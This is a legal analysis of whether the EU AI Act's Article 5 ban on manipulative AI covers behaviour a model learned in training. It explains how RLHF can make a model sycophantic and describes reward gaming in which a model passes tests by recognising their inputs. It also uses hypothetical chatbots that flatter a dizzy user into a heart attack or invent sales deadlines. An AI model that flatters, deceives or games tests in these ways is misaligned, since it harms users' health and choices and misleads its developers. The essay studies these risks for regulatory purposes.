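# Does the EU ban on manipulative AI cover manipulation that a model learned in training?

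## What Article 5 bans and how a model can learn to manipulate

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Most of it sets duties for AI products according to their risk, but Article 5 bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, two of which concern influence over people's decisions. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to do them significant harm, and Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit the weaknesses of certain vulnerable groups in ways likely to do the same. Both bans are fairly easy to apply to a company that sets out to trick its customers, but harder to apply when its product learned the behaviour in training and the company did not intend it.

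Suppose a company offers a well-being chatbot in the EU. Users can rate each reply thumbs up or thumbs down, and the company regularly retrains the chatbot to produce more replies that earn a thumbs up. A man writes that he has decided to train hard twice a day, with no rest days, and that he has been getting dizzy. The chatbot praises his discipline, treats the dizziness as a sign of progress and offers him a harder plan. He follows it and has a heart attack. Nobody at the company told the chatbot to flatter users or play down symptoms. It learned to do so in retraining because encouraging replies had earned better ratings than cautious ones. Has the company violated Article 5?

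The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a well-being chatbot whose advice leads users to exercise to excess without rest or water. In the Commission's view, such a product can break the Article 5 ban even if its provider never intended it. The Guidelines are the fullest official reading of Article 5 and have been available in every official EU language since 29 July 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* page. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

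### The four conditions

In the adopted text, which the Council of the EU published, point (a) covers an AI system that deploys "subliminal techniques" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A subliminal technique works outside a person's awareness, as when an image flashes past too quickly for the viewer to notice it. Point (b) contains no list of techniques. It covers a system that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". For either ban to apply, four conditions must hold at once:

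1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique (point (a)), or exploits one of the listed vulnerabilities (point (b)).
3. The technique or the exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to cause it.

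A plausible causal link must also run from the technique or exploitation, through the changed behaviour, to the harm.

The well-being company meets the first condition by offering its product in the EU, whether or not it charges for it. Whether its technique is covered is less clear, because the Act does not define "purposefully manipulative" and it is open to argument whether "purposefully" requires a human purpose. The European Commission thinks it does not. Point (b) does not use that word, but it protects fewer people. It would cover the man with the training plan only if his age, a disability or his social or economic situation had made him easier to sway. The Commission counts extreme poverty, membership of an ethnic or religious minority, migration status, over-indebtedness and even temporary unemployment as such situations. It does not count loneliness, since anyone may be lonely,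 although a system that exploits loneliness may still fall under point (a).

Under point (a), a technique materially distorts behaviour only if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission bases its standard on EU consumer law, which considers how a practice would affect an average consumer. An authority should consider how the technique would affect an average individual in the group concerned, but it may look at one particular person where the influence is personalised, as it usually is in a long conversation with a chatbot. Point (b) does not require impaired judgement, because the people it protects may already be less able to resist.

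The ban is hard to apply to this example because the man had decided on his regime before he wrote. If he would have kept to it anyway, the chatbot's praise did not distort his behaviour, however bad the advice was. If he was wavering, or if the praise led him to ignore the dizziness, the distortion condition looks much easier to meet. Flattery will often raise this difficulty, since it tends to endorse what a person is already inclined to do.

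The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission judges whether it is significant by its severity and scale, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, and how vulnerable the affected people are. A heart attack clearly qualifies, but bruises or passing discomfort normally don't. Recital 29, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, also includes harm that builds up over time. The ban can apply before anyone is harmed, if harm is reasonably likely. But there is no causal link if the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. If the man had become reckless because of a bereavement the company knew nothing about, that would weigh against applying the ban.

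### Systems, models and the companies behind them

Article 5 applies to AI systems, which the Act defines broadly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system is a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, for "explicit or implicit objectives". A chatbot meets this definition even if nobody has written down its objective, because the objective can be implicit.

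A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the standard example. Quoting recital 97, the European Commission explains on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page that a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. An all-round chatbot built on such a model is a general-purpose AI system, and the bans apply to it as they do to a product with a single intended use. AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, will normally be systems too, because the Commission treats an agent's interface as a system component.

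The Act's wording supports this distinction. Under Article 3, a company can place either a system or a model on the market, but Article 5(1) mentions only systems. A developer who publishes only a language model's weights (the numbers set in training) does not breach Article 5 merely because the model tends to manipulate people, although the Act puts separate duties on general-purpose models. If a company builds an app from the same weights, the ban applies to the app. This makes some sense, because a model on its own does not interact with anyone, and how a chatbot behaves depends partly on the instructions, filters and interface its provider adds.

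*Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which one piece of software calls another, as a way of supplying models, while the Commission mentions them in the Guidelines as a way of supplying systems. Supply through an API therefore does not settle whether a customer has received a system or a model.

The ban also does not cover training itself, so no one is in breach when a model learns to manipulate in the laboratory. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, and the European Commission accepts that developers may experiment in that phase with techniques that point (a) could forbid in a consumer product. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it ends when the product reaches the market. From then on, the system must comply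 throughout its life, including after updates. A chatbot that is lawful at launch may therefore become unlawful if the company keeps retraining it on ratings.

The bans apply to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority. In the example, the company is the provider, and a clinic that licensed the chatbot for its patients would be a deployer. The man at home is neither, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A company can be both provider and deployer, and a breach as either carries the Act's highest fines.

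The regulated acts follow the same division. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying it for first use to a deployer, or for the supplier's own use. The Act does not define "use", but the Commission reads it to cover any moment after those two events and to include misuse, foreseeable or not. Providers try to pass some of the responsibility to their customers. On its help page *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, OpenAI describes itself as a provider of general-purpose AI technology with certain safeguards in place, and tells customers that it expects them to obey the law too. In the Commission's reading, a provider still must not put on the market a general-purpose system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, whatever its terms of use.

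### How training on approval can teach manipulation

A model learns some manipulation from the text on which its developer first trains it. The model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, throughout a very large body of writing. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. Because the aim is to continue any text, the model becomes able to continue sales patter, propaganda and confidence tricksters' letters as well as encyclopaedia articles. The European Commission names this as one way a system may learn manipulative techniques that its provider never intended.

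A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The developer next trains it on sample conversations with good replies until it responds similarly. This works up to a point, but good replies are slow to write, and people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, makes use of that. People see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a single score. The usual formula links the scores of replies A and B to the chance that a person will prefer A:

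P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. The chance is even if the scores are equal, about 73% if A leads by one point, and about 88% if A leads by two. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. They can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public in the same process.

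RLHF rewards predicted approval. Approval often tracks helpfulness, as developers hope, because people tend to prefer answers that solve their problem. But a person rates a reply soon after it appears and seldom reports what happened after following it. The man in the example may well have given his new plan a thumbs up on the day he received it. A rater who cannot check a claim has to judge it by how convincing it sounds, so a confident wrong answer can be rated above a hesitant right one. Raters may also favor replies that agree with them, since most people enjoy hearing that they are right.

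Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is equally likely to give a cautious reply and a flattering one, and that raters choose the flattering reply 60 times in 100. The reward model will then score flattery about 0.41 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. In the idealised version of RLHF, the odds between two replies after training equal the odds before training multiplied by e^(g/β), where g is the gap in scores and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds of flattery against caution move from 1:1 to about 58:1, so the chatbot almost always flatters even though raters chose caution 40 times in 100. Real training doesn't go as far as the idealised version, and developers can choose a stronger penalty, but the model still shifts towards the reply that raters prefer.

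This sequence can happen without anyone wanting users to hear flattery, and without the model having anything like a plan, because training strengthens whatever patterns scored well. In the sense that matters for Article 5, manipulation learned in training is manipulative behaviour that a system acquired from its data or reward signal and that no person designed or asked for.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. When a model learns it from ratings, it is a form of reward gaming, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers meant the signal to measure. Reward gaming need not involve a user. For example, a coding model games its reward if it passes a test by recognising the test's inputs and printing the expected answers. Most sycophancy, such as excessive praise for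 a poem, is legally harmless. Article 5 becomes relevant only where the flattery pushes someone towards a seriously harmful decision.

The Commission writes in the Guidelines that manipulative techniques can "game" RLHF, citing technical work that includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei and colleagues and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison and colleagues. It also accepts that a system may learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance on the task its developers set.

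Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025 to every AI system, whatever its release date. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the wording of both bans unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Each case below tests one of the four conditions.

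## Does the wording require a human purpose?

Nobody at the well-being company wanted its chatbot to encourage a dizzy man to train harder, so whether point (a) covers the chatbot's advice may depend on the undefined word "purposefully". The first draft of the Act did not contain that word, but it required intention in another way.

### How the text changed between 2021 and 2024

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, point (a) banned only systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour. Point (b) contained the same phrase, so under either point someone had to be aiming at the distortion. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports an example the Commission gave in its briefings, in which an inaudible sound in lorry drivers' cabs pushes them to drive for longer than is safe.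 In this example, a person decides what the sound is for, and AI then finds the frequency that works best.

| Text | Techniques in point (a) | Link to behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Subliminal | "in order to" distort | Physical or psychological, caused or likely |
| Council, late 2022 | Subliminal | "objective to or the effect of" distorting | Physical or psychological, caused or reasonably likely |
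| Parliament, June 2023 | Subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | Objective or effect, by impairing informed choice | Significant harm, caused or likely |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | Same as Parliament | Same as Parliament | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely |

The member states' governments removed "in order to" in their negotiating position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), where both points use the objective-or-effect formula. The cover note does not mention this change, though it lists several others to Article 5, such as extending the social scoring ban to private companies. The change mattered because a system could now fall under the ban for its effect on people, even if nobody had intended that effect. However, the list of techniques still contained only subliminal ones, and a chatbot's flattery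 is visible to the user. Leiser (2024), in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, credits the Council with a longer list of techniques, but the Council's document does not support this.

The European Parliament's amendments of 14 June 2023, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023), added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban, along with the word "purposefully". Open flattery could now count as a banned technique, but possibly only if somebody meant it to manipulate. Parliament's version of point (b) covered the exploitation of a person's "known or predicted personality traits" and did not include the word "purposefully". It might therefore have caught a chatbot that had learned to play on one user's need for reassurance. The legislators dropped the reference to personality traits from the final text.

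The changes met some of the criticisms Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had made of the 2021 draft. They had objected that it required intent and that its recitals described systems "intended" to distort behaviour, when few vendors would admit to such an intention. The objective-or-effect formula replaced the wording on intent in both places. They had also complained that the draft ignored harm to groups and harm that builds up without any single serious event. The final article includes groups of persons, and recital 29 includes accumulated harm. The draft recital had also said that intent could not be presumed where distortion came from factors outside the system and beyond the company's control. They thought this left out harms that arise among users, such as discriminatory ratings on dating apps. The final recital keeps that passage but describes such factors as ones the company may not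 reasonably foresee or be able to mitigate.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected mainly to the harm requirement, and pointed to a "reasonable person" test, like the one in Canadian privacy law, as a workable alternative. The legislators kept the requirement. They widened the kinds of harm to include financial loss, but raised the threshold to significant harm. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had also warned that a vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation. The final wording of points (a) and (b) does not directly address that tactic.

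### Who does what in point (a)

Companies or other people perform the acts that point (a) bans, such as placing a system on the market, but the subject of "deploys" is the AI system itself.

The ban's wording does not limit it to organisations that use AI systems in their work, since it also covers placing a system on the market, which is typically the provider's act. English readers may think otherwise because "deploys" resembles "deployer", but the French and German texts use unrelated words for the two. In the French text the system *a recours à* (makes use of) the techniques, while a deployer is a *déployeur*. In the German text the system *einsetzt* (employs) them, while a deployer is a *Betreiber*.

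Likewise, the legislators used "purposefully" to describe the technique, which belongs to the system, rather than forbidding companies to "purposefully market" a manipulative system. The purpose could therefore be that of the company that releases the product, an engineer who devised the technique, or, in some functional sense, the system itself. In the well-being example, it could only be the system's, because no engineer devised the flattery and the company did not want it.

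The Act already attributes something like a purpose to machines, since its definition of an AI system allows for implicit objectives. A chatbot trained on ratings plausibly has the implicit objective of earning good ones. But this may not help to prove a breach. A good rating depended on the man liking the chatbot's answer, not on him training twice a day, so the harmful change in his behaviour looks more like an effect than an objective.

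### Why release is the moment that counts

Article 2(8) exempts development before release. If the chatbot had learned to flatter from the judgments of paid raters before its launch, the release would be the first act that Article 5 could cover.

In the original example, however, the chatbot learned from its customers' ratings after launch. The Council's 2022 text would have helped the company, since it exempted "any research and development activity regarding AI systems" without an end point, and the company could have called its retraining development. The adopted article, as published by the Council of the EU, limits the exemption to the period before release. Even if the company argued that each new version is in development until it goes live, the ban would apply as soon as customers started using that version. A free and open-source licence would not help either, because the Act's exemption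 for such licences does not cover systems that fall under Article 5.

During training, nobody may have wanted the chatbot to manipulate people, but by the day of release the company may have test results showing that it does. If the company releases it anyway, it does so by choice, though perhaps for the sake of good ratings rather than manipulation. Lawyers commonly distinguish between wanting a result and accepting a result one foresees, and the Act doesn't indicate which "purposefully" requires. If foresight is enough, the ban could discourage testing, because a company that tested its chatbot and found manipulation could be in breach while a competitor that never looked would be safe.

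### "Purposefully" beside "effect"

"Purposefully" and "effect" are compatible because they belong to different conditions. "Purposefully" describes the technique, and "effect" describes the link between the technique and the changed behaviour. Suppose the designers of a companion app, a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner, want longer conversations, so they write a message that makes users feel guilty for logging off. One user stays up night after night and loses his job. The designers intended the guilt but not the job loss, so the technique was purposeful and the distortion of his behaviour was an effect. A lawyer who insists on a human purpose can therefore account for both words.

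"Purposefully" comes after the subliminal techniques in the list, so a system that learned by itself to use those would be covered without further argument. Point (b) has no such adverb. If "purposefully" requires a human purpose, the Act would cover learned subliminal influence and the learned exploitation of an elderly person's frailty, but not the learned manipulation of an ordinary adult. The difference is defensible, since the law often protects vulnerable people more strictly and people cannot guard against a stimulus they never notice. It would still be a surprising gap in a ban whose stated aim is to protect people's autonomy.

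It is less clear whether "purposefully" also applies to "deceptive". The phrase could mean "purposefully manipulative, or deceptive" or "purposefully manipulative or purposefully deceptive". One argument for the first reading is that persuasion shades into manipulation, so "manipulative" needs a qualifier to exclude ordinary sales talk, whereas a false statement is easier to recognise. Another is that EU consumer law, from which the Act takes the idea of material distortion, does not generally require that a trader meant to mislead. An argument for the second reading is that innocent mistakes can also deceive people, and the legislators may not have wanted every chatbot error to count as a banned technique.

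The answer matters for sycophancy because flattery often includes falsehoods. The chatbot falsely told the man that his dizziness was a sign of progress. If "purposefully" modifies only "manipulative", his lawyers can rely on that reply without arguing about purpose. If it also modifies "deceptive", they have to show that the reply was purposeful, as they do for the praise.

Recital 29 tends to support the first reading and perhaps goes further. It describes "other manipulative or deceptive techniques" that impair a person's autonomy in ways the person does not notice or cannot resist. It omits "purposefully" and defines the techniques by their effect on the person. But although a recital can help interpret an article, it cannot remove a word from it.

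### The French, German and Italian texts

The Act's 24 official language versions are equally authentic. In French, point (a) covers *techniques délibérément manipulatrices ou trompeuses*, in German *absichtlich manipulative oder täuschende Techniken*, and in Italian *tecniche volutamente manipolative o ingannevoli*. The French and Italian adverbs mean "deliberately", and the German one means "intentionally". Because all three versions include such a word, it is hard to treat the English adverb as a drafting slip. All three also place it before a pair of adjectives, as in English, so none of them settles whether deception must be deliberate.

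The comparison does rule out one argument that works only in English. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, which might suggest that purposes under the Act always belong to providers. But the French, German and Italian terms for "intended purpose" are *destination*, *Zweckbestimmung* and *finalità prevista*, and none is related to that language's equivalent of "purposefully" in Article 5.

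The other language versions also help to show whose "objective" the ban means. In the German version, the words for "with the objective or the effect" come directly before the verb whose subject is the AI system, and in the Italian version they describe the techniques. Neither attaches the objective to the company. French and German each use the same word for the objectives in the definition of an AI system and the objective in the ban (*objectif* and *Ziel*), which supports the idea that the objective can be the system's own. Italian uses different words, *obiettivi* in the definition and *scopo* in the ban.

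When language versions of an EU law diverge, the Court of Justice relies on the purpose and general scheme of the legislation, as it held in *Bouchereau* (1977), rather than following the majority of versions. In *Stauder* (1969), a dispute about cheap butter for people on welfare, the German text required a coupon bearing the buyer's name, while other versions required only one that could be linked to the buyer. The Court chose the less burdensome requirement because it was enough to achieve the scheme's aim. The Court also held in *CILFIT* (1982) that EU law has its own terminology. A German court therefore could not simply give *absichtlich* in Article 5 the meaning that *Absicht* has in German criminal law, where it is the strictest kind of intent and the person is aiming at the result.

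The language versions considered here do not differ on the adverb "purposefully", so the Court would look to the word's context and the Act's aims to determine whose purpose it refers to.

### The case for requiring a human purpose

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that the Act ties manipulation to human intent and so misses the kind that language models are prone to. They give sycophancy as an example, because it arises from training on human feedback and from the exchanges in a long conversation, without malicious design. They read "purposefully" as implying that an authority must prove a manipulative purpose absolutely, which makes such behaviour very likely to fall outside the ban. Leiser leans the same way when he describes Parliament's addition as covering practices that "intentionally" distort behaviour.

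Li and colleagues overstate parts of this. They write that the ban covers only subliminal manipulation, but it also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques that aren't subliminal. Article 5 doesn't require absolute proof, and their discussion of it doesn't address the words "or the effect". But their conclusion doesn't depend on these points, and there are better arguments for it.

The word "purposefully" must exclude something, or Parliament had no reason to add it. People ordinarily use it, and its French, German and Italian counterparts, to describe someone with a mind. In recital 28 the legislators wrote that AI can be "misused" and can provide "tools" for manipulative practices, which suggests a person using the tool. In recital 29 they wrote that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion comes from outside factors, which would be a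 strange remark if intention never mattered. The ban also carries the Act's highest fines, and EU law requires offences with serious penalties to be clearly defined. A company could fairly say it had no warning that manipulation it neither designed nor wanted would count as purposeful.

There is also a policy argument for requiring a human purpose. A ban is the Act's strictest measure and suits conduct that nobody should engage in. A chatbot that flatters people because its training went wrong resembles a defective product, which calls for testing and repair under other rules.

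### The case against requiring one

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The Forum relies mainly on the change in wording from intended distortion to distortion that is merely an effect, which it treats as extending the ban to harm that was not the aim of the practice. The drafting history partly supports this. The legislators removed "in order to" from the article and "intended" from the recital, and a strict reading of "purposefully" would bring back much of what they had removed.

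The argument from "effect" is not enough by itself, though, because that word applies to the distortion, not the choice of technique. In the companion app example, the designers still chose their technique. Recital 29's statement that a company need not intend significant harm has the same limit, because a company can intend to manipulate a customer without intending to hurt him. To succeed, the broader reading must also explain what "purposefully" means when no person had the purpose.

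Drawing on earlier research, Franklin and colleagues judge purpose by a system's incentives and conduct, not its makers' wishes. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increased its reward in training. It acts with intent, in their sense, if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome when it happens, predicts that its action will bring the outcome about, and benefits from the outcome. They treat covertness as a usual but not necessary sign of manipulation, since a guilt trip can work on somebody who sees through it. On this account, "purposefully" excludes manipulation that happens by chance but covers manipulation that follows a systematic pattern, so the word still limits the ban without requiring a human purpose.

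The well-being chatbot partly fits this test. It could have given a cautious reply, flattery had earned it reward, and good ratings were to its advantage. But it is doubtful that it predicted anything, because training may have made flattering replies more likely without giving the model any expectation about how this man would respond. A system that plans therefore meets the test more easily than one that has only acquired a habit, and a sycophantic chatbot may be the second kind. The legislators adopted none of these definitions, so the proposal shows only that the word can have such a meaning.

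A less demanding account would define a technique by how it works on people. Zhong et al. (2024), in *Regulating AI*, identified five manipulative techniques in the literature of cognitive psychology and behavioural economics. A reader can recognise such a technique in a transcript without knowing how the system came to use it. "Purposefully" would then mean something like "of a kind suited to steering people", which is looser than the dictionary sense but agrees with how recital 29 describes the techniques.

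The rules on fines also suggest that the ban does not require a human purpose. Under Article 99(7), an authority that sets a fine must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. This applies to breaches of Article 5, so the legislators evidently expected some companies to breach the bans unintentionally. A defender of the human-purpose reading can answer that a company may negligently sell a system that somebody else designed to manipulate. That is possible, but on that reading few breaches of the bans could be negligent.

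The ban's aim also supports the broader reading, which requires no human purpose. Someone who follows bad advice is no better off because nobody planned it, and a rule that depended on proof of purpose would reward companies for leaving manipulation to the training process and not checking what it had produced. The Court gives great weight to a law's aim where the wording permits, and this wording leaves open whose purpose counts. The broader reading, which the Commission shares with an exception for incidental manipulation, therefore looks more likely to prevail. It is still harder to reconcile with the word "purposefully", and a company that faced a fine for flattery it had tried to prevent would have a serious argument.

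## How the Commission's guidelines treat manipulation nobody intended

In the Guidelines, the European Commission adopts the broader reading of "purposefully", which does not require that anyone intended to manipulate. It then limits that reading so that a careful provider can comply with the ban. About ten of the roughly eighty paragraphs on points (a) and (b) bear on manipulation that a system learned on its own, and the broad statements and the limits are sometimes hard to reconcile.

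### Techniques that nobody designed

The Act leaves "purposefully manipulative" undefined, so the Commission defines it in paragraph 67 of its guidelines. The definition covers techniques that are "designed or objectively aim" to influence, alter or control someone's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. The companion app's guilt-inducing message fits "designed", because its designers wrote it for that purpose. Nobody designed the well-being chatbot's flattery, so it could only fit "objectively aim", which concerns what a technique is directed at, judged from outside.

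In the same paragraph, the Commission writes that neither the company nor the system needs to intend harm. Like the similar statement in recital 29, this leaves open whether the ban requires an intent to manipulate. But the word "objectively" takes human purpose out of the definition.

EU competition law can already identify an aim without proof of intent. The EU treaties forbid agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and the Court of Justice works out the object from an agreement's content and context. In *GlaxoSmithKline* (2009), it confirmed that it need not consider the parties' intention. The comparison is limited because the flattery, unlike an agreement, has no human author.

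In paragraph 69 the Commission applies the ban to systems that manipulate people even though no human intended it. Its reason is largely the grammatical point from the previous section, that the system is the subject of "deploys". The Commission names the two causes already described, manipulative material in the training data and RLHF that a model has learned to game. It offers them as examples, so a company could not escape the ban by pointing to another cause, such as training a chatbot to keep people in the app longer.

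Following recital 29, the Commission also includes techniques that a person notices but cannot control or resist (paragraph 68). Without this, the definition would exclude most flattery, since people can usually tell when somebody is praising them.

The grammatical argument identifies what acts, but the Commission also needs to show that it acts on purpose. A sprinkler waters the lawn, but that doesn't mean it does so purposefully. A better defence of paragraph 69 starts from why the behaviour exists. Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood, although nobody designed it, because animals whose hearts pumped well survived and passed on the trait. Training selects behaviour in a similar way. The well-being chatbot flatters users because flattering replies pleased them and so got better ratings. If those replies had stopped pleasing users, retraining would have made them rarer. In that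 sense the flattery has a purpose, and an authority could establish it without finding a person who had that purpose.

This defence fits RLHF much better than the Commission's other cause, learning from training text. RLHF strengthens a reply because of its effect on a human reader. A model that picks up a con artist's phrases from its training text does so because the text contained them, whether or not they ever worked on anybody. That is hard to call purposeful even in the biologist's sense, and the Commission gives no separate reason for including it. A company whose chatbot learned to manipulate only from training text would therefore seem to have a better case before the Court than one that trained on ratings.

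Even when a model is trained on ratings, its purpose covers only what earned the reward, which in the well-being example was pleasing the user. Manipulation in the sense of paragraph 67 also requires that the technique undermine the user's free choice. A reply both pleases him and undermines his choice if it earns its good rating by clouding his judgement, for example by talking him out of a justified doubt, but not if he merely enjoyed the compliment.

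### False statements and hallucinations

The Commission thinks "purposefully" does not qualify "deceptive", a question the previous section left open. In paragraph 63 it lists subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques as alternatives, attaching the adverb only to the manipulative ones. In paragraph 70 it describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information "with the objective or the effect" of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. Effect is therefore already part of the definition of a deceptive technique, before the third condition is considered.

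The Commission is more cautious about unintended deception than about unintended manipulation, even though the word "purposefully" in the ban applies only to manipulation. In paragraph 69 it writes that the ban covers manipulation without human intent, but in paragraph 73 it writes only that the ban "may" cover deception without it. The reason is probably the exception that follows, since language models often make false statements and few of them resemble fraud.

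The exception concerns hallucination, the tendency of generative AI to produce fabricated or incorrect information that its developers did not intend. The Commission writes that a system that does this incidentally may not be deploying deceptive techniques, given the limitations and state of the art of the technology. This applies particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards to minimise such errors. The Commission adds that the system must not be intended for, or deployed in, sensitive contexts where serious harm is likely, such as health, education and elections.

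A well-being product operates close to health, if not within it, so the company in the example would struggle to rely on the exception even if its chatbot's reply about the dizziness was a hallucination. There is also reason to doubt that it was one, because an ordinary hallucination wouldn't tend to favour what the user hopes to hear and may exaggerate a danger as easily as dismiss one. An authority could test this by describing the same symptoms to the chatbot many times, sometimes as a user who is eager to carry on and sometimes as one who wants permission to stop. If the medical answer changes with the user's hopes, the error isn't incidental in any useful sense, because it follows the pattern that ratings reward.

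The guidelines are less clear about general-purpose chatbots. A provider may not intend its chatbot for health advice, but people ask it about their symptoms anyway, and the Commission does not explain whether this counts as deployment in a sensitive context. If it does, the exception would be of little use to providers of the largest chatbots, whose users ask about health, schoolwork and elections every day. Otherwise, a provider could keep the exception by disclaiming a use that it knows is common. An authority might reasonably consider what the provider knows about actual use, since the exception already depends on the provider's safeguards.

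The exception may also shrink over time, because the Commission ties it to the state of the art. An error rate that was excusable in early 2025 may no longer be excusable once better methods are widely available.

Disclosing that a system is AI gives a company only limited protection from the ban. Other provisions of the Act require providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and the Commission regards such notices as reducing the risk of deception. But it adds in a footnote that notices may not prevent the effect on people's decisions, and that the ban can then still apply. For example, someone who knows they are talking to an AI system may still believe what it tells them about their health.

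### The system's own objective, and effect without any objective

In paragraph 82, on the third condition, the Commission says that the provider, the deployer or the system itself may have the objective of distorting behaviour. It includes the system because Article 3(1) refers to implicit objectives, and it infers that these may include manipulative or deceptive ones that nobody programmed. It also distinguishes the objective from the "intended purpose" that a provider states in its instructions and advertising. That makes sense, because a company that wanted to manipulate its customers would be unlikely to say so there.

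The Guidelines give less argument for this step than for most others. Both examples in paragraph 82 involve human choices. In one, designers built subliminal cues into a chatbot to sell things, and in the other, someone deployed a system to impersonate a person. Article 3(1) connects a system's objectives with how it infers its outputs but does not mention influence over people. Linking those objectives to influence over people requires a further fact about the system, and whether that fact holds depends on what its developers rewarded.

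Suppose a retailer trains a sales chatbot with a reward for each completed purchase and gives it no instructions about method. The chatbot learns to invent deadlines, because customers who fear missing an offer buy more. Its reward depends on the customer's decision to buy, so the objective of changing that decision is almost built into the training. The well-being chatbot needed only a thumbs up to earn its reward. Paragraph 82 would therefore fit the sales chatbot much better, although the retailer never asked for false deadlines.

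An authority will usually not have to settle whether anyone intended the manipulation, because in paragraph 83 the Commission treats intent as sufficient but not necessary. A system also meets the condition if its techniques can materially distort behaviour to the point of undermining free choice. In paragraph 84 the Commission requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the effect, but the effect need not have happened yet. There must be enough indication that it is likely, judged from the circumstances, existing scientific knowledge and information about how the system influences people in real life. Harm counts however long it takes to appear, which is relevant to habits that resemble addiction.

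The Commission's "capable of" standard is lower than the Act's wording suggests. Article 5(1)(a) has "reasonably likely" before the harm but not before the distortion, where it refers simply to the effect. The Commission takes the lower standard from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on misleading and aggressive selling, under which a practice need only be likely to change what the average consumer decides. But the directive contains the word "likely" at that point and the Act does not, so a company could argue that the legislators left it out deliberately.

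There is a good argument that the effect need not have occurred already, though the Commission does not spell it out. The ban covers placing a system on the market, which happens before any customer has used it. If the effect had to have occurred already, a system without a manipulative objective could never break the ban on the day of its launch, and Article 5's ban on placing systems on the market would do almost nothing about learned manipulation.

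In paragraph 84, the Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot. It considers the ban applicable if certain users can reasonably be expected to do things on the chatbot's advice that they would not otherwise have done, and to suffer serious harm such as a heart attack. It is enough that the chatbot can have this effect and that the provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent it.

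The Commission's example is easier than the case of the man with the training plan for two reasons. The Commission stipulates that users would not otherwise have acted as they did, which avoids the difficulty that a flatterer often endorses a plan somebody has already made. It also does not identify which kind of technique the chatbot used. Although the example appears under the heading of effect, the second condition still applies, so an authority would have to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique in the transcripts. Bad advice that a chatbot gives plainly and without pressure may cause just as many heart attacks without meeting that condition.

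### What "incidental" can mean

The end of paragraph 69 sets the first limit on the broad reading. If a system's manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", the Commission does not regard the system as deploying purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. The ban applies only if significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, so in practically every case where a company needs the exception, it has to show both that the manipulation was incidental and that it took precautions.

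The Commission does not define "incidental". The word cannot simply mean "unintended", because the paragraph opens by including manipulation that no human intended, and the exception would then exclude those same cases. It could mean "a by-product of training for something else", but that would exclude almost as much, because developers who train a model to predict text or satisfy raters are always training for something other than manipulation. Both of the causes the Commission names would then produce only incidental manipulation.

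The reading that gives both halves of the paragraph some effect is that incidental manipulation is sporadic, whereas the ban covers a settled tendency. A system shows such a tendency when it repeats the same behaviour in similar conversations, and especially when it adapts the behaviour to the person. On this reading, much of what a model learns in training is more than incidental, because training strengthens tendencies. Sycophancy learned from ratings is a clear case.

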